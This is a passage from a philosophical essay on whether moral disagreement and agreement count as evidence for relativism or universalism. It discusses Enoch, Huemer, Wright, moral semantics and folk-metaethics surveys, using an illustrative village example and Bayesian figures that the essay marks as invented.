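Mackie's explanation supports only the second claim. Realists can accept that claim, because they never expected variation to be evidence for their view. They would face a bigger problem if a broader theory based on ways of life also explained why people agree and why they make moral judgements at all. Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that we should not believe in moral facts because we don't need them to explain anything we observe. Enoch answers that we need them to deliberate. He thinks a magistrate deciding whether to fine the man with the bag cannot deliberate in good faith without believing that some answers are better than others.

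Even if Mackie's argument worked, relativists could not use it as it stands, because he concluded that neither village's verdict is correct, whereas they think both can be.

### The premise that moral truth is accessible

Disagreement would count directly against universalism if people could find moral truth, supposing it exists. David Wiggins stated this idea in 1987 as a condition on truth: people will converge on a true claim under favourable circumstances.

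1. If one moral standard is valid for everyone, people can find out what it requires.
2. If they can find out, they will come to agree under favourable circumstances.
3. Some moral disagreements persist under favourable circumstances.
4. Therefore, no single standard is valid for everyone, at least on the questions where disagreement persists.

The first two steps make up the bridging premise. A universalist can avoid the conclusion by denying the first step and saying that moral truth may be hidden from us. Enoch sees no reason to think that we must have a method of discovering every moral truth, unless one has already rejected realism.

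But this escape leaves realists with a view that Russ Shafer-Landau, himself a realist, described as "a logically coherent position that contains about zero appeal". If a River woman learns that there is a correct answer about the bag but that nobody could ever find it, she is no better placed to decide what to do. Some realists, such as Richard Boyd, include in their definition of realism the claim that people can discover moral truths.

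Most realists therefore weaken the premise to the claim that people can know some moral facts in good conditions. Disagreement among badly informed or prejudiced people is then irrelevant. When philosophers who have studied the arguments for decades still disagree, realists can reply that they mostly disagree about very general principles, which may be among the facts that we can't know. This makes universalism easier to defend, but it also means that universalism predicts less. If only some moral questions have answers that people can find, a universalist who doesn't specify which ones can accommodate any disagreement after it is observed.

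Another way to weaken the premise is to say that some disputed questions have no determinate answer, perhaps because moral words are vague. Critics reply that competent people would notice the vagueness and stop being confident, yet they remain confident on questions such as abortion. Enoch, although a realist, is also unconvinced, because if it is indeterminate whether abortion is permissible, then both those who say it definitely is and those who say it definitely is not are wrong, and the realist has to explain two errors instead of one.

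Disagreement might also undermine moral knowledge without undermining moral truth. Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that a person doesn't know something if someone else denies it and she has no more reason to think the other person is mistaken than to think she is. In the standard example, two friends work out the same restaurant tip in their heads and get different amounts, so neither should be sure until they check. Wong thinks moral disputes are harder, because each side judges the facts by its own values, and people from different traditions often know too little about each other to say whether they are equally well placed to judge. He recommends further investigation, which he allows could end in universalism.

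### How much depends on accessibility

A Bayesian calculation shows how strongly the evidential value of disagreement depends on the accessibility premise. The numbers in it are invented, and they serve only to show the dependence. Let lasting disagreement, meaning disagreement that survives long and careful inquiry, have these probabilities:

- 0.7 if relativism is true;
- 0.2 if universalism is true and moral truth is accessible;
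- 0.8 if universalism is true and moral truth is inaccessible.

Write *a* for the probability that moral truth is accessible, given that universalism is true. The probability of lasting disagreement under universalism is then

0.2*a* + 0.8(1 − *a*) = 0.8 − 0.6*a*,

and the Bayes factor in favour of relativism is 0.7/(0.8 − 0.6*a*). The last three columns of the table show what someone should believe after observing lasting disagreement if she began by thinking relativism and universalism equally likely and considered no other view.

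| *a* | Bayes factor for relativism | Relativism | Universalism, accessible truth | Universalism, inaccessible truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 73% | 19% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 49% | 1% | 50% |

People who observe the same lasting disagreement can therefore draw quite different conclusions from it, depending on how likely they think it is that moral truth would be accessible (*a*). The disagreement is moderate evidence for relativism if *a* is close to 1 and weak evidence if *a* is one half. If *a* is below one sixth, it slightly favours universalism.

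In every row, the combination of universalism and accessible truth becomes less probable. In the middle row, it falls from 25 percent to 8 percent. A universalist who begins with *a* = 0.5 and remains a universalist should now give accessibility a probability of only 0.2, so she has much less reason to expect that anyone will discover what the single standard requires.

A survey cannot supply the value of *a*, because *a* depends on what kind of thing moral truth is and how much of it people are able to discover. The other numbers are open to dispute too. A relativist who thinks that human needs are much the same everywhere might put the probability of lasting disagreement at 0.3, which would reduce the Bayes factor in the first row to about 1.2. Adding the error theory would also change the percentages. If it made lasting disagreement as likely as relativism does, the observation would not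 help distinguish the two theories.

### Explaining disagreement without giving up universalism

Much of Enoch's paper can be read as a case for raising the 0.2 figure. He argues that the usual shortcomings, manipulation and the difficulty of moral questions would often lead people to disagree even if there were one moral truth they could discover. He also doubts that disagreement always needs a special explanation, since agreement may be more surprising among creatures as fallible as we are.

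Enoch's main explanation for moral disagreement is self-interest. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger have argued that people in rich countries should give almost all their money to famine relief. Even if they are right, Enoch finds it unsurprising that almost nobody agrees with them, because anyone who did would have to either give up nearly everything or admit to living very badly. Self-interest also makes it unsurprising that slavery had its defenders in the American South and its critics in the North. Mathematicians seldom have much to lose when someone proves a theorem, which could explain why they disagree less. People disagree more about scientific questions in which they have a stake, as some creationists do in the age of the Earth.

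Self-interest explains some disputes better than others. Rural Tseltal speakers have no obvious interest in judging harmful omissions as severely as harmful actions, and other people have no obvious interest in distinguishing the two. Enoch calls his explanations sketches that need empirical work, but he adds that an opponent must rule them out before inferring that there is no moral truth.

He also thinks that the best explanation of disagreement depends partly on what one already has reason to believe. Someone with strong independent grounds for realism should expect explanations that fit realism to be better. So the argument has limited force on its own, though it could still decide the question when the other considerations are close.

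Enoch concedes that if agreement would have supported realism, then realism is somewhat less well supported without it. This follows from probability theory, because if a possible result would raise the probability of a hypothesis, its absence must lower that probability, though perhaps only slightly.

### Wong's and Harman's case for relativism

Enoch sets relativism aside in his paper, so he does not compare how well relativists and universalists explain disagreement. Wong argues that relativists explain it better, relying on disputes in which both sides recognise the same values but rank them differently.

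Wong's main example is the conflict between relationships and individual rights. Confucian ethics and the Ubuntu ethics of southern Africa give a very high priority to right relationships with other people, while much modern Western philosophy starts from the individual's welfare or rights. Wong grew up in the American Midwest with a mother who thought fulfilling one's responsibilities mattered most and could not understand her neighbours' obsession with happiness, and he partly agreed with her. Neither side in such a conflict needs to be ignorant of a fact or blind to the other's values. For example, a person can care about free speech and still want to restrict speech that destroys trust between groups.

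Wong claims that his moderate relativism fits the best explanation of both the similarities and the differences between moralities. If people everywhere need both relationships and some freedom, both values should appear everywhere, but people may rank them differently. A universalist can accept this account and add either that one ranking is correct but hard to discover, or that the single valid standard lets each society choose among several rankings. Wong's explanation favors relativism only if these additions are less plausible than the claim that several rankings are valid.

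According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral relativism, Harman based his relativism on the view that telling someone she ought to do something implies that she has reasons that can motivate her to do it. He thought people usually have such reasons only because they have implicitly agreed with others on how to behave. Suppose River people have an unspoken agreement that whoever carries off a bag must pay for the loss, even after an honest mistake. The man with the bag ought to pay if he is a party to that agreement, but the judgement does not apply to him if he comes from Hill and never joined it. Harman's view therefore predicts that moral demands will vary with people's agreements.

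But many philosophers think that a cruel person ought to stop even if nothing in her could motivate her to, and Wong himself rejects the link between obligation and motivation. A survey could show that River people have such an agreement, and even that Hill people feel no motivation to follow it, but the claim that people are obliged to do only what they could be motivated to do is another bridging premise and needs a separate defence.

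### Convergence over history

Some realists argue in the opposite direction, taking growing agreement as evidence of a moral truth that people are gradually discovering. Huemer (2016) gives a detailed version in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. He argues that societies have been moving for centuries towards liberalism, by which he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion.

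Huemer's evidence covers many practices. The murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, whereas about half are now. Aristotle approved of hunting people to enslave them, but every country has since made slavery illegal. Attitudes to torture, conquest and women's right to vote have moved the same way. Huemer thinks these changes look nothing like random drift, because they fit together, have continued in one direction for centuries, and affect nearly every society.

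Huemer then rejects explanations that do without moral truth. Genetic change is far too slow to explain, for example, why the United States ended legal segregation in the 1960s. He also doubts that the same genes make people liberal once they are rich and secure, because aristocrats in the past were both and were usually the oppressors. Others might explain each change separately, for example by arguing that slavery suited farming better than industry, but Huemer thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if unrelated causes had also ended torture and given women the vote. He finds it simpler to say that liberalism is correct and that people have slowly come to see this, much as they gave up local stories about the Earth's origin and came to accept the same account.

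Huemer's argument is strongest against explanations that give each change a separate cause. But a single cause could produce all the changes without moral truth. For instance, trade, schooling and travel may lead people to treat strangers as equals, which would affect slavery, voting and war together. The changes in different countries are also not independent evidence, because empires, treaties and social movements carried the same ideas from one country to another. Huemer's comparison with science, like Smith's claim about past moral agreement, also depends on how much of the agreement came from reasoning.

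### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

Evidence of agreement also comes from ethnography. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do, to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting other people's property. They predicted that people would consider all seven good wherever they occurred.

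They tested this on written ethnographic records from 60 societies around the world. Readers coded each relevant passage by whether the society regarded the behaviour as good or bad. Of 962 judgements, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk islands in Micronesia, where people admired someone who stole openly because it showed he was not afraid of others. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most of the societies, with similar frequency in every region.

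This is good evidence against an extreme form of descriptive relativism, in which societies have nothing moral in common. It provides much less evidence about how people rank the seven behaviours when those behaviours conflict, and Wong locates the important differences in these rankings. In the Chuuk case, bravery outweighed respect for property. The records also depend on what ethnographers noticed and thought worth writing down.

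These findings are awkward for Huemer's argument. Deference to superiors is among the seven, although liberals have spent centuries attacking inherited rank, and Huemer cites the belief that one's own children matter more than other people as an apparent evolutionary bias. If worldwide agreement shows that a value is correct, both attitudes gain support. But if some worldwide attitudes are biases, a realist needs more than agreement to tell which shared values are true.

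### Shared needs without shared truth

Hanno Sauer drew the opposite conclusion from moral agreement in *The argument from agreement* (2019). He argued that if moral facts were independent of human minds, we should expect a lot of disagreement about them, but that people agree on a great deal. He therefore counts agreement as evidence against realism. The invented numbers give a similar result for one form of universalism. Lasting agreement has a probability of 0.2 if there is a universal moral truth that people cannot find and 0.3 under relativism, so it slightly favours relativism. The probability rises to 0.8 if people can find the universal truth, and agreement then favours universalism. Sauer's argument does not apply to universalists, such as Kantian constructivists, who think that moral truth depends on rational agents.

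Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) offers an evolutionary explanation of moral agreement. Our ancestors left more descendants if they cared for their children and returned favours, so natural selection would have encouraged those attitudes whatever the moral truth was. Street then asks realists how evolution is related to the moral truths they believe in. If the two are unrelated, it would be an enormous coincidence for evolution to have led us to true moral beliefs. If realists say that evolution favoured people who could detect moral truths, they are making a scientific claim, which Street thinks is a worse explanation than the simpler one that these attitudes helped people survive and reproduce.

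Shared needs can make agreement much weaker evidence for universalism. With *a* = 0.9 and the original numbers, lasting agreement is about 2.5 times as probable under universalism as under relativism (0.74 against 0.3). If shared needs would produce agreement with probability 0.7 both under relativism and under an inaccessible universal truth, the ratio falls to about 1.1 (0.79 against 0.7).

Huemer can accept much of Street's explanation, because he thinks evolution accounts for the illiberal values of the past. He denies that it accounts for the belief that strangers are our equals, which runs against the biases one would expect evolution to produce. Other realists reply that morality is about meeting shared needs, so attitudes that evolved to meet them would be roughly correct. They can then use the evolutionary explanation to support universalism, but only if they assume this account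 of what moral truth consists in.

### Wright's test

In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Crispin Wright proposed a test for objectivity, Cognitive Command, that does not depend on how much people actually disagree. A subject passes only if we can know *a priori*, without observation, that any disagreement about it involves a cognitive shortcoming, leaving aside vagueness and similar complications.

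Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, explains the idea with photographs. If two photographs of the same scene show incompatible things, a camera must have been faulty or someone must have misused it. If moral judgements represent facts in the same way, then whenever two people's judgements conflict, at least one person must have made a mistake in forming hers or lack the ability to judge. By contrast, two people can disagree about whether a joke is funny without either having missed anything, and it makes little sense to say that a joke is funny in a way that nobody could ever detect.

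Wright accepts that confusion, ignorance and prejudice cause many moral disputes. Realists have to show that some such failing must cause every moral dispute, including those about animals, suicide and individual freedom, and he doubts that they can.

No survey could show that every possible moral dispute involves a cognitive fault. Suppose researchers found a factual error or a lapse in reasoning in each of 10,000 moral disputes. That would not rule out a possible dispute without one. A survey could not easily refute the claim either, because if researchers found no fault in a dispute between Hill and River, a realist could say that they had overlooked one. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a cognitive fault. Hill people may think River people lack mercy, but Wright distinguishes a moral failing of that kind, which only someone who already holds a moral view can see, from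 a failure to perceive or reason correctly.

Some critics think the test is too easy to pass, because two people who disagree about whether the evidence justifies a judgement must differ about the evidence, and so one of them has made a mistake. Wright (2021), in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism and Faultless Disagreement*, acknowledges that most theorists now consider it incoherent to say that two people disagree and neither is at fault, even about jokes and matters of taste. If they are right, we need another way to draw the contrast between photographs and jokes.

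Failing the test would not establish relativism. Wright thinks moral judgements could still be true in a more modest sense, if the standards of moral thinking justify them and would still do so however much more people learned and reflected. Those standards might gradually converge, which would give everyone a single standard without requiring realism, or they might always be local to a culture or period, as relativists believe.

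Wright also challenges realists to show that moral facts explain something besides moral beliefs. Ice on a pond explains why someone believes that the pond is frozen, and also why the goldfish gather at the bottom and why a person slips. Wright cannot think of anything comparable that an obligation explains except through people's awareness of it. Huemer says that slavery ended because it was unjust, but on his account the injustice had its effect through people who came to recognise it. Someone who doubts that these people were perceiving a fact can accept the same history and say that their beliefs alone explain why slavery ended.

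### The same verdicts from rival theories

Complete agreement about which acts are right or wrong would not settle why they are right or wrong. Baumann (2022) develops this point from two projects in moral philosophy. Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival traditions support the same principles. In the Kantian tradition, these are the principles everyone could rationally will. In the second, they are the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them, and in the third, the principles nobody could reasonably reject. Other philosophers, known as consequentialisers, claim that for any plausible theory they can construct another that gives exactly the same verdicts but bases them only on the consequences of acts.

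Consequentialisers turn each moral requirement into a claim about which outcomes are good. Suppose one theory says that a person must return a stranger's bag because the stranger has a right to it. A consequentialiser can say that an outcome in which someone keeps a stranger's bag is bad in itself, and give that badness enough weight to match the first theory in every case. Both theories require the person to return the bag, but for different reasons.

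Baumann compares this with cases in science in which two incompatible theories predict all the same observations. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List made the same comparison in 2017, distinguishing a theory's verdicts about what to do from its reasons for them. Baumann uses the comparison to argue for scepticism. If even our best moral theory has an equally believable rival with the same verdicts, we should believe neither. His argument depends on the success of Parfit's project and the consequentialisers', which he doesn't defend. It also depends on the rivals being equally believable, and someone could object that a theory built only to copy another's verdicts is less believable.

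Universalists and relativists both face this difficulty. If a standard only determines which acts are right, two theories that give the same verdicts describe the same standard in different words. If it also determines why those acts are right, Hill and River could score every act identically and still live by different standards. Asking people to explain their scores might reveal this difference, but the explanations would show which theory each village holds, not which is true.

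## Whether moral language and people's own views on moral truth add evidence

Some relativists hold that a sentence such as "He did wrong" is true or false only by somebody's standard, much as "January is a winter month" is true only for one hemisphere. This is a claim about language, so how people use the word "wrong" is more direct evidence about it than their choices and ratings are. Researchers have also asked people whether both sides of a moral dispute could be right.

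### Three accounts of one sentence

Suppose Ruth, who lives in River, says of the man with the bag, "He did wrong." Hal, who lives in Hill, replies, "He did not do wrong." They agree on all the facts, and each applies their own village's standard correctly.

According to invariantism, "wrong" means the same thing whoever uses it, and what Ruth says is simply true or false. Hal denies what she asserts, so at least one of them is mistaken.

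Contextualists hold that the speaker's standard is part of what she says. On this view, Ruth's sentence means roughly that the man did wrong by River's standard, and Hal's means that he did not do wrong by Hill's. Both sentences can be true, so Ruth and Hal don't contradict each other, just as two people on the telephone don't when one says "It's raining here" and the other says "It isn't raining here".

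Max Kölbel and John MacFarlane have developed versions of a third account, assessor relativism. On this account, Ruth does assert the same claim that Hal denies, but the claim is true or false only relative to the standard of whoever assesses it. It is true by Ruth's standard and false by Hal's. They contradict each other, yet neither has made a mistake by their own standard. Kölbel calls this faultless disagreement.

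| Account | What Ruth says | Does Hal contradict her? | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariantism | He did wrong | Yes | No |
| Contextualism | He did wrong by River's standard | No | Yes |
| Assessor relativism | He did wrong | Yes | Yes, each by their own standard |

Contextualists and assessor relativists also disagree about whether someone who changes her standard should take back her earlier judgments. Suppose Ruth moves to Hill and comes to judge as Hill people do. If contextualists are right, her old remark was about River's standard and is still true, so she needn't take it back. MacFarlane thinks she should, because the remark is false by the standard she holds now. People who change their minds do tend to say "I was wrong about him", which is awkward for contextualists but is what both relativists and invariantists would expect.

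Hal could also naturally begin his reply with "No, you're mistaken", and contextualists have to explain why. One explanation is that people can disagree without contradicting each other. *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?* (Dogramaci 2021) distinguishes disagreement in content, where two beliefs cannot both be true, from disagreement over what to do and over how to use words. Ruth and Hal may be arguing about whether to fine the man, in which case Hal's "no" rejects the fine.

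Contextualists must also explain why people rarely say "by our standard". *Aspects of Folk Morality* (Sarkissian, 2016) borrows an example from Peter Railton. A host who tells a guest to help himself to whatever is in the fridge has not allowed him to load all the food into his car. Both understand the limits, so the host does not state them. Neighbours in River may likewise leave their standard unstated because they share it. That explanation works less well for Ruth and Hal, who do not share one.

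Assessor relativists can take Hal's "no" at face value, but they must explain why he should say it. If he knows that Ruth's claim is true by her standard and that neither standard has priority, it is unclear what he is accusing her of. Crispin Wright has remarked that most theorists now find such faultless disagreement incoherent.

### Whether two communities are talking about the same thing

Invariantists assume that Ruth and Hal mean the same thing by "wrong". Ruth and Hal both speak of blame, fines and apologies when they use the word, but that may not be enough to make it about the same thing in both villages.

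The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O but another substance that looks and tastes the same. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water". Most philosophers agree that when the inhabitants say "Water is not H₂O", they are not contradicting us, because their word refers to the other substance.

Richard Boyd applied a similar theory of reference to moral words. Roughly, he held that a word refers to whatever property causes people, over time, to say mostly true things with it. In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons answered with a case they called Moral Twin Earth. Suppose that on Earth the property that guides people's use of "wrong" has to do with the consequences of acts. On Moral Twin Earth, people feel guilt more readily and sympathy less readily, and the property that guides their use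 of "wrong" has to do with duties that hold whatever the consequences. In both places people use the word to criticise one another and to decide what to do. On Boyd's theory the two words refer to different properties, so a visitor from Earth who argued with the locals about breaking a promise would be talking past them. Horgan and Timmons thought this was plainly the wrong result, because the visitor and the locals seem to disagree about what is wrong. They concluded that Boyd's theory must be mistaken.

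Hill and River could be a small Moral Twin Earth. If bad intentions guide the use of "wrong" in Hill and losses guide it in River, Boyd's theory may imply that Ruth and Hal are both right, but about different things. The two villages' ratings would then measure different properties.

Anyone who finds it obvious that Ruth and Hal disagree will reject this reading, but Dogramaci does not find such cases obvious. He is sure he disagrees with his colleagues and his congressman, but he asks whether the ancient Egyptians really disagreed with the Aztecs about whether it is "permissible" to remove the heart of a human sacrifice. He does not think a survey would help, because he sees no reason to trust other people's impressions more than his own.

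### Charity and the argument for relativism

Davidson's argument about translating the word "tree" relied on the principle of charity. Dogramaci examines a version of the principle that concerns what people believe, rather than how an interpreter should proceed. On this version, the right account of someone's beliefs is the one that makes as many of them true as possible, within certain constraints.

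He argues that Harman and Street both depend on this principle, though neither names it. Both worry that moral disagreement works like a lottery. If ten communities all contradict one another and none has special evidence, the chance that any given one is right is at best one in ten. Harman responds with an analogy from physics. Before Einstein, people believed that two events either happen at the same time or do not. Einstein showed that simultaneity holds only relative to a frame of reference. Harman thinks it would be mean-spirited to conclude that everyone's earlier judgements about simultaneity were false, and prefers to interpret them as true relative to a frame. He treats moral judgements the same way, as true relative to a moral framework. Street argues that nobody can avoid making judgements about what she has reason to do, or avoid thinking that those judgements are fairly reliable.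 She concludes that we must understand them in a way that makes their reliability more than luck, and she thinks only relativism does so.

People used to think that being a reason was a relation among, say, a fact, a person and an act. Relativists add a fourth element, the person's moral framework, and say that only the four-place relation exists.

Dogramaci accepts the charity but denies that it leads to relativism. He argues that Harman and Street overlooked another way to interpret every community's beliefs as mostly true, which is to attribute a different moral concept to each community. The framework then helps determine which concept people in River have, but it is not part of what they say when they use that concept. He compares this with "Snow is white". Whether someone who says this is right depends on her speaking English, but the sentence is about snow, not English. Different communities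 also have different concepts for their local foods. The Aztecs said true things about avocados and the Egyptians about olives, but nobody infers from this that truths about food are relative.

The two proposals differ about Street's example of Caligula. On her view, he has no reason to stop torturing people. On Dogramaci's, we are right to say that he has a reason to stop, and this would remain true whatever he valued. Everyone's beliefs come out equally true on both proposals, so charity gives no reason to choose Street's, which has the more shocking consequence.

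This is a strong objection to inferring relativism from disagreement and charity alone, but Dogramaci's own proposal is hard to classify. Under it, when Hill people call an act wrong, they mean that it is wrong for everybody, including River people, and they are right. River people can say "That is not wrong" about the same act and also be right, because their word expresses a different concept. No single standard then settles their dispute. Dogramaci also has to say where one moral community ends and another begins, which he admits is hard. He wants a racist congressman to share his concept, so that the congressman is mistaken rather than talking about something else.

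A critic may add that the lottery has only moved from beliefs to concepts. Ruth, who used to wonder whether River had the right beliefs, could now wonder whether it has the right concept of wrongness. Dogramaci replies that the word "right" in that question already expresses one of her own community's concepts, so she has no further question to ask. That will not satisfy someone who has to decide whether the market that both villages use should fine the man, because the villages still want incompatible things whether they share one concept of wrongness or have two.

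Other versions of charity don't settle the question either. David Lewis thought we interpret someone's beliefs correctly when we make her as rational as possible, and Robbie Williams has argued that on this version rival communities do disagree. Dogramaci answers that it depends on what counts as evidence for a moral belief. If the evidence is intuitions, and these involve different concepts in Hill and River, then maximising rationality will also give the villages beliefs that involve different concepts.

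### Asking whether both sides could be right

Most philosophers have assumed that ordinary people think moral questions have objectively correct answers. Goodwin and Darley (2008) tested this assumption in an influential paper, *The psychology of meta-ethics*. In their first experiment, 50 Princeton students read 26 statements about ethics, social conventions, taste and fact. One of the ethical statements was that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad. The students said how far they agreed with each statement and whether it was true, false or an opinion.

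The experimenter then picked five statements on which a student had a strong view, two of them ethical, and told her that somebody else had disagreed with her. She could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither was mistaken, that she might be mistaken and the other person correct, or "other". Goodwin and Darley counted a student as fully objectivist about a statement if she called it true or false and thought that anyone who disagreed was mistaken.

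On average, the students treated ethical statements as almost as objective as scientific facts, and as clearly more objective than conventions or tastes. Sarkissian reports that in the moral cases, 70 percent said the other person was mistaken. But their answers varied widely by topic. Most students said it was true that robbery and racial discrimination are wrong, while large majorities classed statements about abortion and assisted suicide as opinions. In follow-up work, Goodwin and Darley gave people invented figures for how many of their classmates agreed with a moral statement. People who saw higher figures treated the statement as more objective.

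In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Sarkissian, Park and colleagues suspected that whether participants say one side of a disagreement must be wrong depends on whom they imagine as the other party. If two Americans disagree about whether January is a winter month, most people will say that one of them is wrong. They may change their answer if they learn that one of the two is Australian.

The researchers tested this on 223 students at Baruch College in New York. Each student read about a man who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and another who stabs a passer-by to test a new knife. In each case, a classmate thought the act was wrong and another person thought it was permissible. For a random third of the students, this other person was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For another third, he belonged to the Mamilons, an isolated warrior tribe in the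 Amazon. For the rest, he was a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in love or friendship whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong.

| Who thinks the act permissible | Average agreement that at least one must be wrong |
|---|---|
| Sam, a fellow student | 5.4 |
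| A Mamilon | 4.4 |
| A Pentar | 3.2 |

A second experiment, with 151 students in Singapore, found the same pattern, but weaker. The identity of the other judge accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in answers in New York and about 4 percent in Singapore. Answers also varied widely within each group, so many students who read about Sam must have answered well below the average of 5.4.

Sarkissian and colleagues concluded that people have no fixed commitment to objective moral truth and move towards relativism as they consider more distant ways of life. But participants may instead have doubted that a Pentar, the extraterrestrial in the study, understands what it is to kill a child. If the Pentar does not understand the act, it may not really be disagreeing with the classmate. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, changed several features of the design,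 including what it conveyed about the extraterrestrial's ability to understand the act, and found high rates of objectivist answers.

### What the answers measure

Even if participants understand every word, their answers may not reveal which view they hold. Pölzler (2018), in *How to Measure Moral Realism*, finds several ways the wording of these surveys can cause this problem. A noncognitivist thinks moral judgements are neither correct nor mistaken. If the form offers only "both of you can be correct" and "at least one of you must be mistaken", she has to choose an answer she rejects, and researchers may then count her as an objectivist.

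A cultural relativist who believes that an act is wrong if most people in a culture condemn it will also say that only one person is right when two members of the same culture disagree. An earlier study asked children about a dispute between Sarah and Sophie over hitting and kicking, with drawings that showed the two girls face to face, as if they lived in the same place. Universalists and cultural relativists would therefore both answer that only one girl is right. The students' answers about Sam are ambiguous for the same reason. To tell the two views apart, a study needs to ask about a disagreement between cultures.

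Pölzler also objects to the phrase "surely mistaken" in Goodwin and Darley's question, because people may choose it to express how certain they feel. Someone can be sure that abortion is permissible without thinking this is objectively true, or be unsure and still think there is an objective answer. Goodwin and Darley wanted to know whether people think moral truth is independent of minds, but later researchers often confused this with whether people think it is the same for everybody. Only the second question is relevant to choosing between universalism and relativism.

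Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, make a more basic objection, arguing that most participants do not take the questions to be about the nature of moral truth. Goodwin and Darley had asked people why they thought the other person disagreed with them, and discarded 7 of 102 answers that showed a misunderstanding. Bush and Moss reviewed 100 of those answers and judged that far more showed a misunderstanding. In 41 percent, the participant clearly attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral views. In 44 percent, the participant understood it in some other way, often by supposing that the other person had special circumstances in mind, such as an emergency that could justify robbing a bank. The remaining 15 percent were unclear.

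They found further evidence in James Beebe's surveys about matters of fact. Forty-five percent of Americans and 53 percent of participants in China said that two people who disagree about whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday could both be correct. Only 8 percent of Americans said the same of a disagreement about whether New York is further north than Los Angeles. Those who said both people could be correct about Caesar probably meant that either could turn out to be right, since nobody knows, not that the truth is relative. If people read moral questions the same way, they will give more "relativist" answers on controversial topics such as abortion, which is what researchers have found.

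Using the word "objective" does not solve the problem, because people often don't understand it as researchers intend. When Bush and Moss asked 57 Americans what it means to say that moral truth is objective, 23 described something closer to relativism, for example that everyone has different views about what is moral. After the two researchers discussed the answers, one thought that three participants had given the intended meaning, and the other thought that none had.

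Bush and Moss sorted these answers to check their own hypothesis, and their test was so strict that they doubted whether even "it's a fact, not an opinion" was good enough. A person can also understand a distinction without being able to define it. If all the unclear explanations in Goodwin and Darley's data came from people who had understood the question, then 56 percent of participants understood it. But the conclusion that many participants misread these questions holds however the unclear explanations are counted.

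When so many participants misread the question, the raw percentages are very weak evidence. Suppose 30 percent of participants say that both sides of a moral dispute could be right, and only 41 percent read the question as intended. The share of relativists among those who understood the question could then be anywhere from zero, if none of them gave the relativist answer, to 73 percent (0.30/0.41), if all the relativist answers came from them.

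### Attempts at better questions

Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra (2022), in *Moral progress, knowledge and error*, avoided disputes between two people. They asked whether it is possible to make progress on a question, to know the answer and to get it wrong. For each, participants could say that this was possible in relation to an objective truth, that it was possible only from the perspective of a culture or an individual, or that it was not possible at all. The researchers analysed answers from 409 people, nearly all of them American. About half of these people considered whole subjects, with these results:

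| Subject | Objective progress possible | Objective knowledge possible | Objective error possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 47% | 48% | 45% |
| Social conventions | 48% | 54% | 51% |
| Personal preferences | 50% | 50% | 43% |
| Science | 84% | 83% | 78% |

The other participants considered particular statements, such as that abortion is permissible or that selling children on the internet is wrong. They gave the objective answer about 28 to 34 percent of the time for the moral statements. Most of the philosophers and philosophy students in a second study also did not choose the objective answers about morality. Pölzler and colleagues concluded that people mostly do not believe in objective moral truth.

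Some of the comparison figures suggest that misunderstanding persisted. Half the participants said that people can discover the objective truth about personal preferences. Perhaps they meant that it is an objective fact whether Jane prefers tea, which is true but not what the researchers were asking. When asked about particular scientific statements, including that the earth is flat and that water is H₂O, participants said only 46 percent of the time that objective error was possible. The other answers can rarely have meant that the shape of the earth depends on a culture's perspective. The gap between science and morality is better evidence than either figure alone, but only if people misread the questions about equally often for both subjects.

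People may also have social reasons for their answers. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues propose in *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2025) that saying both sides could be right signals tolerance of disagreement, while saying only one side can be right signals intolerance. In their experiments, participants considered relativists more tolerant, more empathic and more desirable as company, and considered objectivists more serious about morality. Participants changed their answers when asked to impress a person who agreed or disagreed with them, but not when merely told that such a person would evaluate them. The experiments therefore show that these answers affect a person's reputation, but they do not show that concern for reputation explains answers in ordinary surveys.

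Bush and Moss recommend detailed interviews, which would at least show how people understand a question. Researchers could also teach participants the distinction before asking about it, but participants might then report views they formed during the lesson, and the lesson can bias their answers. Pölzler criticises one set of instructions that used the taste of peanut butter ice cream to explain how a statement can be neither true nor false. Participants may have noticed that tastes differ and concluded that any statement people disagree about is neither true nor false.

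### From what people presuppose to what is true

If better questions showed that almost everyone in Hill and River thinks only one side can be right about the man with the bag, that would be good evidence about what ordinary moral talk presupposes. Some philosophers, including David Brink, go further and argue that if people treat morality as objective, we should presume that it is until we have a strong reason to think otherwise. That presumption is only as reliable as people's ability to tell whether morality is objective. Most people are well placed to know whether they are using "wrong" to criticise somebody, but it is less clear that they can tell whether a single standard underlies the word.

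Error theorists such as Mackie can accept the finding, because they already think ordinary moral judgements claim an objective truth that does not exist. The opposite finding, that people make no claim to objective truth, would be a bigger problem for their view because, as Sarkissian points out, it would then be hard to say what people's error is. Universalists could accept either result, since one standard could be valid for everyone even if most people believed there were several.

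A firm result about meaning would not settle the matter either. Suppose linguists established that "wrong" always means "wrong by the speaker's standard". Ruth and Hal would then both have said something true about the man. A universalist could accept this and still believe that one of the two standards is the one everybody should live by. She might need to invent a word to say so, because "should" may also shift with the speaker, but the lack of a word for such a standard would not show that there isn't one.

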